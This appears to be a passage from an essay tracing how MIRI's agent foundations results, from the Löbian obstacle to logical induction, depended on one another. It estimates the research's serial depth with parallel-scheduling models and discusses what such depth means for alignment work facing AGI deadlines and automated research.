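Logical induction therefore borrowed a tool from reflective oracles that was also available from another source. The contribution of the Benford test and limit coherence is harder to replace. Neither appears in the logical induction criterion, and someone could have reached it from Hacking's question by asking which bets a gambler with limited time could find. Nobody did so in the 49 years between Hacking's paper and the walk to work on which Garrabrant had the idea. He was looking for a single method that would achieve two specific goals, so the earlier results closely guided his search.

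### Problems that came after logical induction

The five-and-ten problem for logical inductors involves a trader whose misleading bets the market never settles, so this version can't be stated without the market. But the underlying problem, how agents judge actions they never take, was already part of the work on tiling before logical induction appeared in 2016. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein 2013) applied it to the proof-based agents of the tiling draft. Fallenstein wrote the note at the December 2013 workshop that also produced the note on the procrastination paradox, and it builds on still earlier work by Vladimir Slepnev, Yudkowsky and others.

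The same is true of the difficulty of deciding as if one didn't yet know a fact. The version for logical inductors uses the 2016 definition of a logical inductor, but the basic dilemma dates from 2009 or earlier. Demski's theorem about trolls and Eisenstat's answer to it don't use logical inductors.

The table classifies the main links. "Order" means that the later step used nothing essential from the earlier one.

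| Earlier step | Later step | Dependence | Other source for what the later step needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle | Procrastination paradox | Attention | Yablo's queue and McGee's theorem |
| Löbian obstacle | Probabilistic reflection | Attention | Tarski, Kakutani and Gaifman, all by 1964 |
| Procrastination paradox and probabilistic reflection | Return of the paradox for reflective probabilities | Statement | None |
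| Probabilistic reflection | Reflective oracles | Tool | Nash's use of Kakutani's theorem in 1950 |
| Probabilistic reflection | Logical uncertainty | Order, perhaps some attention | Good in 1950 |
| Work on self-trust | Benford test | Order, perhaps some attention | Savage in 1967 |
| Demski's prior and the Benford test | Inductive coherence | Attention and tool | Weaker forms of coherence by Good and Hacking |
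| Benford test and limit coherence | Logical induction | Attention | Hacking's and Eells's requests for a weaker betting standard |
| Reflective oracles | Logical induction | Tool | Defensive forecasting in 2005 |
| Logical induction | Five-and-ten problem for inductors | Statement | The version for proof-based agents, by 2013 |
| Logical induction | Updateless choice for inductors | Statement | The basic dilemma, by 2009 |
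| Logical induction | Demski's theorem about trolls | Order | Bayes' rule and known facts about provability |
| Demski's theorem about trolls | Eisenstat's prior | Attention | Demski's 2012 prior supplied the tool |
| Logical induction | Tiling theorem of 2018 | Statement | None |
| Logical induction | Subsystem alignment | Order | Known limits on testing programs |

In all four links marked "statement", the later result tests or extends one particular construction. The links between whole subjects are looser. In most of them, the earlier work drew attention to the later problem, and the mathematics needed was usually decades old.

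### People who reached the same ideas separately

Garrabrant devised his first method for assigning probabilities to sentences before he had any contact with MIRI. It was so close to Demski's prior that Demski thought the two might be equivalent. This suggests that neither needed the other's work, and that anyone who started from coherence and wanted a natural way to assign probabilities to undecided sentences was likely to arrive at a similar method.

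The case is weaker evidence than one involving two strangers would be, because both men attended the same local meetup for readers of Less Wrong, the online forum where much of this research appeared, and may have picked up the same questions there. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, almost nobody else was working on the problem, so a long gap between two results may mean only that nobody had time to work on the second.

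Vanessa Kosoy approached logical uncertainty through computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. She and Alexander Appel published the approach in August 2016, a month before *Logical Induction* came out. It draws questions at random from some source and looks for a fast program whose average squared error is at most negligibly larger than that of any other fast program. If no fast program can predict late digits of π, the best estimate of the probability that such a digit is a 7 is about 10 per cent. This is the behaviour required to pass the Benford test, and Kosoy's definition does not need a market, random theories or self-referential sentences. But it covers only questions with definite answers, not sentences that the axioms leave undecided.

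These cases suggest that research on logical uncertainty didn't depend on earlier research on self-trust. It did rely on other earlier work, since Demski and Garrabrant both used Gaifman's definition of coherence.

### The 2013 dispute about delays in theory

If the mathematics for most of these steps was available for decades, why did nobody take them sooner? Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, raised this question in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013). His post started the discussion in which Steinhardt and Fallenstein argued about the Löbian obstacle.

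Muehlhauser claimed that theoretical research suffers large and unnecessary delays. For example, he asked why nobody had described probabilistic reflection until 2013, although the ideas behind it go back at least to the 1940s. He also asked why philosophers hadn't seriously discussed how to act under uncertainty about moral theories until 1989, even though the necessary ideas existed in Jeremy Bentham's time. Another of his examples was Good's 1959 argument about an "intelligence explosion", which no professional philosopher had analysed until 2010.

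He expected easy discoveries to remain in subjects that have no profitable use, that few people have worked on, that have recently gained new tools, or whose results matter only to people with unusual views. When challenged, he added that young researchers choose topics that will get them tenure, or continue with what they have been doing.

Steinhardt disagreed. In his experience, somebody had already explored almost every promising idea he had, including the clever ones. He usually made progress when a problem required several tools that were each fairly rare in his field. For example, his paper on verifying systems with random behaviour needed a kind of optimisation over polynomials, a technique from statistics for bounding random processes, and skill at replacing a hard optimisation problem with an easier one. Another researcher had published a similar method, but it didn't work for systems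 of practical size because, Steinhardt thought, the researcher lacked that last skill. He guessed that machine learning researchers find most of the easy applications of a new tool within five years.

He had a less flattering explanation for MIRI's quick results. Some of them concerned a type of decision theory that MIRI had invented and nobody else studied, so naturally new theorems were easy to prove. He compared this to his high school hobby of inventing mathematical objects and working out their properties. Muehlhauser replied that he hadn't counted that work as an example of delay. Christiano thought fast progress was unsurprising because there were so many plausibly important problems for each capable researcher.

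Muehlhauser suggested that he and Steinhardt might be talking about different scales, since researchers could work efficiently on a problem once they had chosen it and still take decades to choose it. The history of MIRI's results fits this reading fairly well. Christiano and his three colleagues found reflective probabilities after about a week of concentrated work, so a lack of interest seems to explain most of the 49 years between Gaifman's paper and their result. Logical induction fits Steinhardt's account better, because it combined mathematical logic, betting arguments, complexity theory and fixed points, and few people knew all four.

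Another participant objected that the examples depended on hindsight, because the solution to a philosophical problem tends to look obvious within a generation or two of being found. A second commenter similarly argued that the path from one concept to the next looks short afterwards, but people may have tried a great many other paths before they found it. The delay would then reflect how hard the search was rather than wasted time.

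A third commenter compared these cases with Bell's theorem in physics. In 1935, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics must leave something out. In 1964, John Bell showed that a large class of theories meant to fill the gap would contradict the predictions of quantum mechanics. The proof needs only first-year university mathematics, yet it took almost thirty years to find, and Einstein never found it. The example shows that long delays occur even in a prestigious field full of talented people, but it doesn't settle whether they are avoidable, because a proof can be easy to follow and still hard to think of.

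The same commenter's other example was the event horizon of a black hole. Someone objected that Karl Schwarzschild had found the relevant solution of Einstein's equations within months of their publication in 1915. The reply was that physicists didn't recognise the horizon in that solution as a one-way boundary until 1958. Similarly, logicians had known Löb's theorem for 57 years before MIRI treated it as a limit on agents that build successors.

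Some apparent delays have a simpler cause, which is that a prerequisite was missing. One participant quoted a complaint that people took nearly six thousand years after the invention of the wheel to put small wheels on a suitcase. Others replied that small wheels are useless without smooth floors. Logical induction may have depended on complexity theory in the same way. When Hacking asked for a weaker betting standard in 1967, today's usual definition of a fast program was only a few years old.

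The participant who raised hindsight challenged Muehlhauser to name an easy discovery that nobody had made yet. Muehlhauser gave reasons why delays happen but didn't name such a discovery. Someone else offered a candidate from physics. Quantum mechanics breaks Bell's limits but obeys looser ones named after Boris Tsirelson, and the commenter suspected that the explanation would look obvious once somebody found it. Such a prediction is a fairer test than a list of old papers, because nobody can choose it with the answer in mind. The older sources in the table don't pass that test, since the step from Yablo's queue to the button is easy now only because someone has already described the button.

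## Estimating the serial depth of this research

Computer scientists face a similar question when they divide a calculation among several processors, and they have a standard way of answering it. It uses three quantities:

- W, the work, is the time that all the tasks would take one worker.
- D, the depth, is the time that the longest chain takes, where each task in a chain needs the one before it.
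- p is the number of workers.

The Princeton course notes *Scheduling Parallel Computations* describe D as roughly the time a calculation would take on a machine with infinitely many processors.

With p workers, the job takes at least W/p, because they can't do more than p months of work in a month. It also takes at least D, because nobody can start a task before the one it depends on is finished. The finishing time is therefore at least the larger of W/p and D, as in the lecture notes *High Performance Computing 5*. If nobody sits idle while a task is ready, the time is at most (W − D)/p + D, a limit that goes back to a theorem Richard Brent published in 1974.

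Suppose a project has five tasks that take one month each: writing a definition, proving three lemmas that use the definition, and proving a theorem that uses all three lemmas. W is 5 months. D is 3 months, one each for the definition, any one of the lemmas, and the theorem.

- One worker needs five months.
- Two workers need four. They prove two of the lemmas in the second month and the other in the third.
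- Three workers need three months, and so do a hundred.

For two workers, the formulas give at least 3 months and at most (5 − 3)/2 + 3 = 4. *Brent's Theorem & Task Level Parallelism* derives the upper limit by sorting the tasks into D stages so that no task depends on another in the same stage. Here the stages contain one, three and one tasks. A stage with k tasks takes k/p months, rounded up to a whole number, which is never more than (k − 1)/p + 1. Summing this bound over the stages gives the upper limit. If one of the lemmas didn't need the definition, someone could prove it in the first month, and two workers would finish in three months.

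Research fits this model only loosely. A programmer can list the tasks in advance and give any of them to any processor, but researchers often learn what the next task is only by finishing the last one, and many of their attempts fail. The calculations below are therefore only illustrations.

### The research history as a graph

We can treat each problem or result in this history as a task and draw arrows to it from the ones it followed from. Most of the arrows come from the earlier classification of links by type of dependence. We add one from logical uncertainty to the Benford test, which is a precise version of part of that problem. We also add one from inductive coherence to logical induction, because MIRI (2016) stated that its papers on inductive coherence and on learning from delayed results "led directly to" logical induction.

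The table sorts the sixteen tasks into stages, first with every link included and then with only the necessary ones. A link counts as necessary if nobody could have stated the later result without the earlier one, or if the later result adapts a construction whose only known source is the earlier one.

| Stage | Counting every link | Counting only necessary links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Löbian obstacle; Demski's prior | Löbian obstacle; procrastination paradox; probabilistic reflection; reflective oracles; logical uncertainty; subsystem alignment |
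| 2 | Procrastination paradox; probabilistic reflection | Return of the paradox for reflective probabilities; Demski's prior; Benford test; logical induction; Demski's theorem about trolls |
| 3 | Return of the paradox for reflective probabilities; reflective oracles; logical uncertainty | Inductive coherence; Eisenstat's prior; five-and-ten problem for inductors; updateless choice for inductors; tiling theorem of 2018 |
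| 4 | Benford test | |
| 5 | Inductive coherence | |
| 6 | Logical induction | |
| 7 | Five-and-ten problem for inductors; updateless choice for inductors; Demski's theorem about trolls; tiling theorem of 2018; subsystem alignment | |
| 8 | Eisenstat's prior | |

The longest chain has eight steps if we include every link: the Löbian obstacle, probabilistic reflection, logical uncertainty, the Benford test, inductive coherence, logical induction, Demski's theorem about trolls, and Eisenstat's prior. If we include only the necessary links, the longest chain has three steps, for example logical uncertainty, logical induction, and the tiling theorem of 2018. I. J. Good had already taken the first of these three steps in 1950.

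If every step took one unit of time, one worker would need 16 units under either count. Four workers would need 8 to 10 units under the first count and 4 to about 6 under the second.

Eight is too high because two links in that chain, from probabilistic reflection to logical uncertainty and from logical induction to the theorem about trolls, are only chronological. The first link even puts logical uncertainty two stages after Demski's prior, although that prior was an attempt to deal with logical uncertainty.

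Three steps may be too few, depending on whether logical induction needed the partial answers that came before it. Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that neither partial answer was particularly compelling on its own, but that having both led to logical induction. In Garrabrant's slightly different account, he noticed what the Benford test and limit coherence had in common, and inductive coherence was a subgoal he had set along the way. If logical induction needed the Benford test, the necessary chain has four steps. If it also needed inductive coherence, the chain has five: logical uncertainty, Demski's prior, inductive coherence, logical induction and the tiling theorem.

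Both men describe how the group found the result, but they don't say whether there was another way to find it. The definition of the logical induction criterion doesn't use either partial answer, which is evidence for a serial depth of three. But for 49 years nobody got from Hacking's question to the criterion, and that favours a depth of four or five.

The counts also depend on how finely we divide the work. The table has one step, inductive coherence, between the Benford test and logical induction. Garrabrant's history has at least seven: the first algorithm, a cleaner framework, the definition of inductive coherence, Fallenstein's solution, the algorithm with sleeping experts, a stronger test and an algorithm that passed it. If each of these had needed the one before, the chain would have fourteen steps instead of eight. A count of steps is therefore more useful when compared with another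 that divides the work in the same way than it is by itself.

### Why elapsed time is not serial depth

The steps also took very different amounts of time. Christiano and his colleagues found reflective probabilities in about a week, while the Benford test took months. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* gives enough dates to measure how long part of the chain took.

| Interval | Approximate length | What happened |
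|---|---|---|
| August 2014 to March 2015 | 7 months | From posing the Benford test to the first algorithm that passed it |
| March 2015 to February 2016 | 11 months | From that algorithm to the condition that combined both partial answers |
| February to September 2016 | 7 months | From the combined condition to the published paper |

The first two intervals add up to eighteen months, but the depth of this part of the research was less than that. D includes only time that no number of extra workers could have saved, and more workers could have saved much of the eighteen months.

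Few people were working on the problem, and some of them had other jobs. According to Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, MIRI had moved to full-time technical research only in 2013. The 2015 paper on the Benford test has six authors, but only Garrabrant and Demski listed MIRI as an affiliation, and each of them also listed a university. Garrabrant joined MIRI full time in December 2015 and had the central idea of logical induction about two months later. The extra time may have helped, but by then he had also been thinking about the problem for more than a year.

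Garrabrant's group spent about six months of the first interval on failed attempts. If each attempt took a month and had a one in seven chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, one team would need seven months on average to succeed. Seven teams trying different ideas would need about a month and a half on average, with a 66 per cent chance of at least one success in the first month.

This calculation assumes the attempts were independent. If the group learned from each failure what to try next, more teams would have saved much less time. Garrabrant doesn't say which was closer to the truth.

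The table below shows how much depends on the answer by comparing a chain of six months with one of twelve. It assumes that the eighteen months contained eighteen person-months of work. All of these numbers are invented.

| Full-time workers | Finishing time if the longest chain takes 6 months | Finishing time if the longest chain takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 6 to 9 months | 12 to 13.5 months |
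| 12 | 6 to 7 months | 12 to 12.5 months |

One worker would take eighteen months in either case, so the calendar can't tell us which chain is the real one.

Writing up results also took time. Garrabrant found his first algorithm in March 2015, and MIRI dates the technical report to 12 October. Garrabrant and Taylor proved the main result of *Logical Induction* in February 2016, and the paper came out that September. Each paper therefore appeared about seven months after the discovery. Researchers who already knew the result could start on the next step during those months, but outsiders had to wait for the paper.

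The group's caution about publishing also made the public record lag behind the research. In April, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) presented finding one algorithm with both properties as the remaining problem. By Garrabrant's account, the group had found one in February and was still unsure whether to make it public. An outsider who took up the question in April could have spent months repeating finished work, which would have added to the total work but not to the depth. Anyone who dated the steps from MIRI's publications would also conclude that combining the two answers took from April to September.

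### Where the work could spread out

The April announcement describes two lines of work that could run in parallel. *Inductive Coherence* is about logical relations between claims, while *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, is about frequencies. The second paper treats each slow calculation as something to predict before its result arrives, with delays that can grow without limit. Its algorithm compares forecasters on predictions spaced far enough apart that each result can arrive before the next prediction is due. If one forecaster makes the best possible use of the available results, the algorithm's predictions approach that forecaster's.

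According to MIRI, the methods for one problem didn't appear to help with the other. Two teams could therefore have solved them at the same time without talking to each other. Instead, Garrabrant worked on both, which made the research take longer but didn't increase the number of steps that had to happen in sequence.

Alongside these two lines, Kosoy was developing an approach to logical uncertainty using complexity theory, and Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar were building trust between proof systems into HOL, a logic that software can use to check proofs. Their 2015 paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, used parametric polymorphism, one of the ways around the Löbian obstacle, and didn't need the work on logical uncertainty.

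The graph narrows at logical induction. After both partial answers existed, the next task was to find a condition that covered both, and this took one person's idea. More people could have looked for the condition, but they couldn't have divided the work. Once they had it, researchers could study the five-and-ten problem, updateless choice and tiling for logical inductors in any order or at the same time.

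### How long reviewers thought the results would take

Open Philanthropy's review gives an outside view of how much work was involved. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI chose five. The reviewers were four technical advisers, including Christiano and Steinhardt, and eight external academics, of whom seven were computer science professors and one was a graduate student.

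In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewers answer a question about how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results.

| Result | Estimate by outside reviewers |
|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | About 20 people in the world could start immediately, and one of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year |
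| *Inductive Coherence* | None. One reviewer left the question blank, and the other couldn't judge |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | A day or two for a competent graduate student, according to one reviewer. A couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, according to the other |
| Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors | Reviews not published |
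| Logical induction | No outside review, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality |

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers also thought the output as a whole was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would be considerably faster. At least seven people had contributed to the five results. If we take one to three years as W, seven people working full time would have needed only about two to five months, provided that no task had to wait for another. This estimate is rough, because the advisers were judging how much the papers achieved, not how many hours they took. Still, it suggests that the amount of work alone doesn't explain the eighteen months.

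The estimates for single papers also leave out part of the work. The question asked how long someone would take "if working on these questions", which excluded the time needed to choose the question and see that it was worth answering. The reviewers had also read the solutions, which could make the work look easier. Before the reviews began, Yudkowsky predicted this problem in an email that Soares published. He wrote that the useful core of a good technique would probably be so simple that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that." That may be true of important ideas, but reviewers would react the same way to ideas that really were easy.

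There is some evidence that the shortest estimates were too short. The reviewer who suggested a couple of weeks asked why the paper on delayed results hadn't used the standard method of weighting each forecaster by its past accuracy. Soares replied that this method fails on an example in the paper, where results come in longer and longer runs and a single fair coin decides each run. By the end of a long run of heads, the method puts almost all its weight on the forecaster that always predicts heads, even though the next coin is as likely to land tails as heads. Someone who began with the standard method would have needed more than one attempt. But Soares also agreed with the other reviewer that the paper's algorithm was "pretty easy to come up with".

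The same reviews show how hard it is to recognise a step in a chain before the next step is public. The reviewer who gave the estimate of a day or two didn't expect the paper to lead to significant future work, and had no way to know that MIRI's researchers had already gone from there to logical induction. One of the technical advisers who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* came closer. This adviser thought the difficulty of reconciling MIRI's two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself, and could imagine it "panning out".

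The review is also relevant to p, the number of workers. If only about 20 people could start on a task like the one in the HOL paper, a funder couldn't quickly put a hundred on it. Open Philanthropy estimated that $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year because it had strong reservations about the research. In 2017, it recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years.

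### Routes that left no record

All of these estimates come from one case, and mostly from people who took part in it. Garrabrant admits in his history that he can't remember exactly when he had each idea. MIRI was answering negative reviews of the two papers when it claimed that they led to logical induction. Both accounts are plausible, but neither is a record kept at the time. People also tell this story because it ended in a result. A line of work that stopped after two steps would have left a shorter chain and probably no history.

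A graph of what happened includes only the routes that people took. A shorter route to logical induction may have started from defensive forecasting in 2005, but we can describe it only because Vovk and colleagues published its first half. Any route that nobody started on would be missing from both counts.

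## What serial depth implies for research with a deadline

Many who worked on agent foundations expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not the theory was ready. If they were right, a long enough chain of necessary steps could make the theory late even with plenty of money and staff.

### Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth

Yudkowsky made this case in June 2013, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. FAI stands for friendly AI, an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. His argument has four steps:

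1. The long-term future depends mainly on whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI first.
2. Friendly AI needs a theory of stable self-improvement, which probably takes many insights that build on one another.
3. Developers can assemble unfriendly AI from many separate pieces, and can use computing power in place of some insights. Extra people and money therefore speed it up more.
4. Economic growth brings extra people and money to both kinds of work, so it helps unfriendly AI more.

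He concluded that slower growth was probably good news, and that he would prefer a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. He didn't recommend trying to slow the economy, which he thought would have little effect and could be risky.

One commenter used a numerical example to illustrate a similar worry. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that people now do 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 35, which leaves less time for anything to change the odds that friendly AI comes first.

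In both cases, safety researchers complete about 100 units before the deadline, because they always do a tenth as much work as the others. If only the amount of work mattered, growth would make no difference. Growth does harm if safety research contains a chain of sequential steps that takes longer than 35 years.

### Christiano's doubts and Grace's reply

Christiano replied that the argument relied on too many claims at once:

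- The type of AI people build is the most important influence on the future.
- This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
- The main difficulty with that theory is its serial depth.
- A small boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel AI research is.

He saw no way to defend a probability above one half for any of these, and put the chance that all five were true below 1 per cent. He estimated that even if all five were true, an extra 1 per cent of economic productivity for a year would make the future only 0.002 per cent worse. Any effect on the risk of war would matter far more.

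Yudkowsky gave the first claim odds of at least 5 to 1, the third and fourth together between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the last at least 10 to 1. He thought the second was irrelevant. If we treat the claims as independent and multiply their probabilities, even the lowest odds give about one half. He also objected to the method, since anyone can make an event, even the moon landing, look improbable by listing enough supposed requirements and leaving out the other ways it could happen.

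That objection is fair, but it doesn't answer Christiano's doubts about the individual steps. For example, he asked what would happen if a million skilled workers joined the economy for a single year. They would make AI research more parallel only if much of the relevant research happened that year. He also compared AI to a dam whose safety depends on understanding it before it is built. Few people would expect extra engineers to make the dam less safe because one of them might stumble on a way to build it too early. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it.

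Katja Grace, who later co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought he had the effect of growth backwards. If the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise do side by side, and a field loses less knowledge when novices replace experienced people. For example, if driverless cars and other conveniences turned an eight-hour research day into a ten-hour one, sequential work that would have taken 25 years would take 20.

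Grace's argument holds when growth makes each researcher more productive, while Yudkowsky's holds when growth adds researchers. In practice, growth can do both, so serial depth alone doesn't show that growth is generally bad for safety.

### When to start

In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should work on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. His main argument for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. People see distant threats less clearly, so early research may address the wrong risk, or a part of the problem that others would have solved anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

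Serial depth was one of Ord's reasons to start early. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are, and deep research may be similar. But Ord was "least certain" of this factor. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, while he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. With that much time left, a series of steps that takes two years would give researchers no reason to hurry.

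Some readers replied that early research also shows people what the problem is and attracts others to it. Ord had allowed for this, but a project chosen for those reasons doesn't have to be the start of a long series of steps that each depend on the one before.

### Soares's model

In 2022 Soares described a model in which the chain was long. It concerns aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means making an AI that can do most intellectual work pursue what its designers intend. He supposed that this would take 1,000 person-years of research, divided as follows:

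- 900 person-years come in chunks of 5 years, which different people can work on at the same time.
- 100 person-years come in four chunks of 25 years. The four can run side by side, but nobody can finish any one of them in less than 25 years.

The table shows how long the project would take with different numbers of researchers, all equally capable.

| Researchers | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years |
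| 20 | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years |
| 184 | 25 years |
| 1,800 | 25 years |

With 40 researchers, four take the long chunks and the other 36 complete five short chunks each, so everyone finishes in year 25. With 184, 180 people finish the short chunks in five years and then wait twenty years for the other four. Soares thought a realistic project would waste a great deal of effort. It might put 1,800 people on the parallel part for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which again comes to 900 useful person-years.

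Suppose AGI is 26 years away. The project can succeed with a year to spare if the four long chunks start almost immediately. Now suppose some research completes all 900 parallel person-years at once but also brings AGI two years closer. The deadline is now year 24, but the long chunks still end in year 25, so the project fails. Soares was answering researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more. He argued that two units of progress on alignment don't make up for one unit of progress towards AGI if the alignment progress is of the wrong kind.

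The conclusion depends heavily on the 25-year figure. If people could split the four long chunks into five-year chunks, 200 researchers would finish the whole project in five years, and losing two years from a 26-year deadline would hardly matter.

Soares chose a long period because, in his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often develops around slightly wrong concepts. Progress then depends on a new generation that knows the technical tools well but can still look at the problem differently. He thought that going through this several times in 25 years would be fast.

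The agent foundations work gives only weak support for such a number. Its necessary chain may have had three to five steps, and researchers completed some of them in a week or a few months. But those steps didn't finish the theory, and the remaining ones could be much slower.

A reader of Soares's post asked whether the same model applies to building AGI. If AGI also depends on a long chain, research on its parallel parts may not bring the deadline forward. The argument against research that helps both safety and AGI therefore needs evidence about both chains.

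### Do good researchers speed each other up?

In 2023 Soares added that strong alignment researchers tend to pursue separate directions, so adding another researcher doesn't speed up the others. One person with experience in academia wasn't surprised. He guessed that, even among competent researchers interested in the same topic, only one pair in 200 to 1,000 would think about a new problem similarly enough, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive.

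Ten researchers form 45 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 200 chance of working well together, the chance that at least one does is about 20 per cent. At 1 in 1,000, it is about 4 per cent. But a hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which at the same odds would include between 5 and 25 good ones. So even at these pessimistic odds, a larger field should eventually produce more useful partnerships, as long as people could find each other.

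Ten people working independently on separate directions make ten attempts at a problem. This helps if the problem needs one good idea that nobody can predict, but not if that idea depends on the results of nine earlier ones.

There are also counterexamples, such as Taylor's help with logical induction. Christiano gave another in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019). Some people at OpenAI had started from debate, in which AIs argue with each other and a human judges, and others from amplification, in which people use AI help to answer questions too hard for them alone. The two groups had ended up running increasingly similar experiments.

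### Does alignment have to pass through this theory?

All the examples Soares gave of serial work were theoretical, such as Einstein's theory of general relativity. A reader objected that theory is unusual and that engineering is much easier to divide, citing rapid technical progress in wartime. Soares had made a similar distinction. He thought many people could study the behaviour of existing AI systems at once, but that theories of how minds work would take longer chains of serial work. A defender of his view answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows what a solution would involve, and that large numbers of engineers could help once someone finds out.

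The disagreement is therefore partly about whether safety depends on the theory at all. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four arguments for MIRI's kind of research:

| Argument | What the research would provide | Is it necessary for alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about how AI can fail | No |
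| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agents and reasoning, with or without an exact theory | Yes |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI from the ground up | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict the behaviour of any AI | Yes |

The serial depth of agent foundations limits AI safety only if one of the last three arguments is right. If the research is merely useful, a deadline halfway through the sequence of problems would prevent the later steps from contributing, but it wouldn't make safety impossible.

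The three stronger arguments also imply different chains. A theory that covers every possible AI is much more demanding than one that covers a single design. Clearer concepts may be useful before any exact theory exists, so the chain leading to them could be shorter. Rice and Manheim point out that supporters of the research have sometimes left it unclear which argument they are making.

Christiano's later view requires less theory before the deadline. He used to think an AI would have to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought that an AI which respected people's short-term preferences well enough would let them notice mistakes and correct course later. People could then take many of the theoretical steps after powerful AI arrives, though the chain of steps would be no shorter. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had made a related suggestion in 2013, that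 an AI might pass its goals to a few carefully designed successors and never attempt the endless self-modification that a tiling theory describes.

### What a million AI researchers could do

AI systems may also do some of the research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), one leading developer's computing power could run an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, if the AIs take about as much time to run as today's systems. The paper also warns that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work or find the most valuable research hard to divide.

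Economic models of research often put no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, uses a model in which the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers raised to the power 3/4. With everything else held fixed, a million times as many researchers would work about 31,600 times as fast, and 25 years of research would take about seven hours. One reason to doubt such a result, which the paper notes, is that researchers could finish the easily divided tasks first and then have to wait for experiments that can only run one after another.

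Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, builds this limit into the model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The paper adds a quantity called parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people or AIs divide research and combine the results. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort available or the effort these tools can use at once. If the tools can coordinate only 10,000 of a million AI researchers, the rest add nothing until the tools improve.

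Trammell describes what could happen once AIs can do all the research and their numbers grow rapidly:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research effort, progress keeps accelerating as the standard models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

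He still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion. But he argues that nobody can predict its timing without knowing how quickly parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied.

He gives two reasons why AI research won't divide perfectly into parallel work. First, each training run contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't shorten any of them. This hardly affects research like logical induction, which needed proofs but no training runs. The second reason applies to theory as well. Researchers in a large group have to avoid repeating work and have to learn from one another's results. AIs can share notes and code instantly, but copies of one model also tend to share its biases, and a thousand copies that all try the same failed approach are no better than one. Trammell suggests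 that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more optimistic, calling it "a strong assumption" that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers would have a negligible effect on progress. That seems right for research as a whole, but it doesn't show how much they would shorten a single serial chain. In Soares's model, a million new researchers would finish the 900 parallel person-years in five years but would not shorten the 25-year chunks.

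### More copies or faster thinking

Faster researchers could finish the chain sooner. If an AI can do all the work in a 25-year chunk at ten times human speed, the chunk takes two and a half years. One such AI would finish a long chain sooner than a million copies that think at human speed.

People might still have to do part of the work, such as judging whether a new definition captures what they care about. If this takes 5 of the 25 years, an AI that does the rest ten times as fast reduces the total to 7 years, and one that is a thousand times as fast reduces it only to a little over 5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for research in general. If people are slow to hand over the tasks that only they can do, those tasks eventually determine the speed of the whole project.

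That paper also distinguishes between making AI cheaper to run and making it more capable. Cheaper AI works like population growth because it adds researchers. More capable AI raises the limit on what the existing researchers can achieve. In a long chain of problems, greater capability could also mean better judgement about which ideas to try, which might have let a researcher skip some of the failed attempts to pass the Benford test.

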